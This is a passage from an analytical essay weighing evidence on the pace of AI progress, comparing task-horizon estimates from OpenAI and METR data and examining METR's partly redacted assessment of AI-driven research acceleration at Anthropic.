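| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 80% success, progress looks slow, as Naam says. At 50%, the horizon more than doubled in seven months, a doubling about every five months, which is not far from METR's trend. The 80% figures are less reliable because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the two ranges. Both sets of figures describe the same agents in the same company, so quoting only one largely determines how fast progress appears to be.

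Other problems with the data could favour either side. As agents improve, researchers probably give them harder work, which would hide some of the progress. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figures upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. OpenAI produced the data and has an interest in how people interpret them.

The difference in level between the benchmark and real work looks more solid. Astra's 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks is about 18 times the 2.2 hours that OpenAI's data imply for real work. That is a strong reason not to treat the benchmark as a description of a researcher's job. It is weaker evidence about the date, because at one doubling every five months the real-world horizon would grow 18-fold in about 21 months. Naam accepts this point, so his claim that real-world progress is slower matters more to his argument than the size of the gap.

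### When the forecaster can't publish the evidence

The most influential recent evidence for fast progress is also the hardest to check. METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes the main result, which is that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on the company's capability index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI had caused most of the acceleration by October 2026.

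In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a much smaller speed-up this year, of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Mowshowitz also calculates that the result puts the world several months ahead of the scenario *AI 2027*. By its authors' grading, the world had been behind that scenario at the end of 2025. Progress may have sped up since then, but the two comparisons also use different measures, so an evaluator should ask which measure a forecaster means by "ahead of schedule".

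Very little of the reasoning behind METR's result is public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster.

An outsider can still look for rival explanations. Naam points out that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. To separate these causes, a reader would need the evidence that Anthropic withheld.

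Another check is to compare the published numbers with each other. Anthropic's staff told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, yet capabilities grew only 1.9 times as fast. Both figures could be right if research is mostly waiting for experiments to finish, but the staff may also be mistaken. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster, when they had actually taken 19% longer. Those tools were much older, but the trial is a good reason to give self-reported productivity little weight.

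For the rest, a reader has to judge the source. METR's access depended on Anthropic's cooperation, and Mother Jones says this has led critics to question whether METR can act as a check on the company. But METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table shows which premises nobody outside the two organisations has been able to examine.
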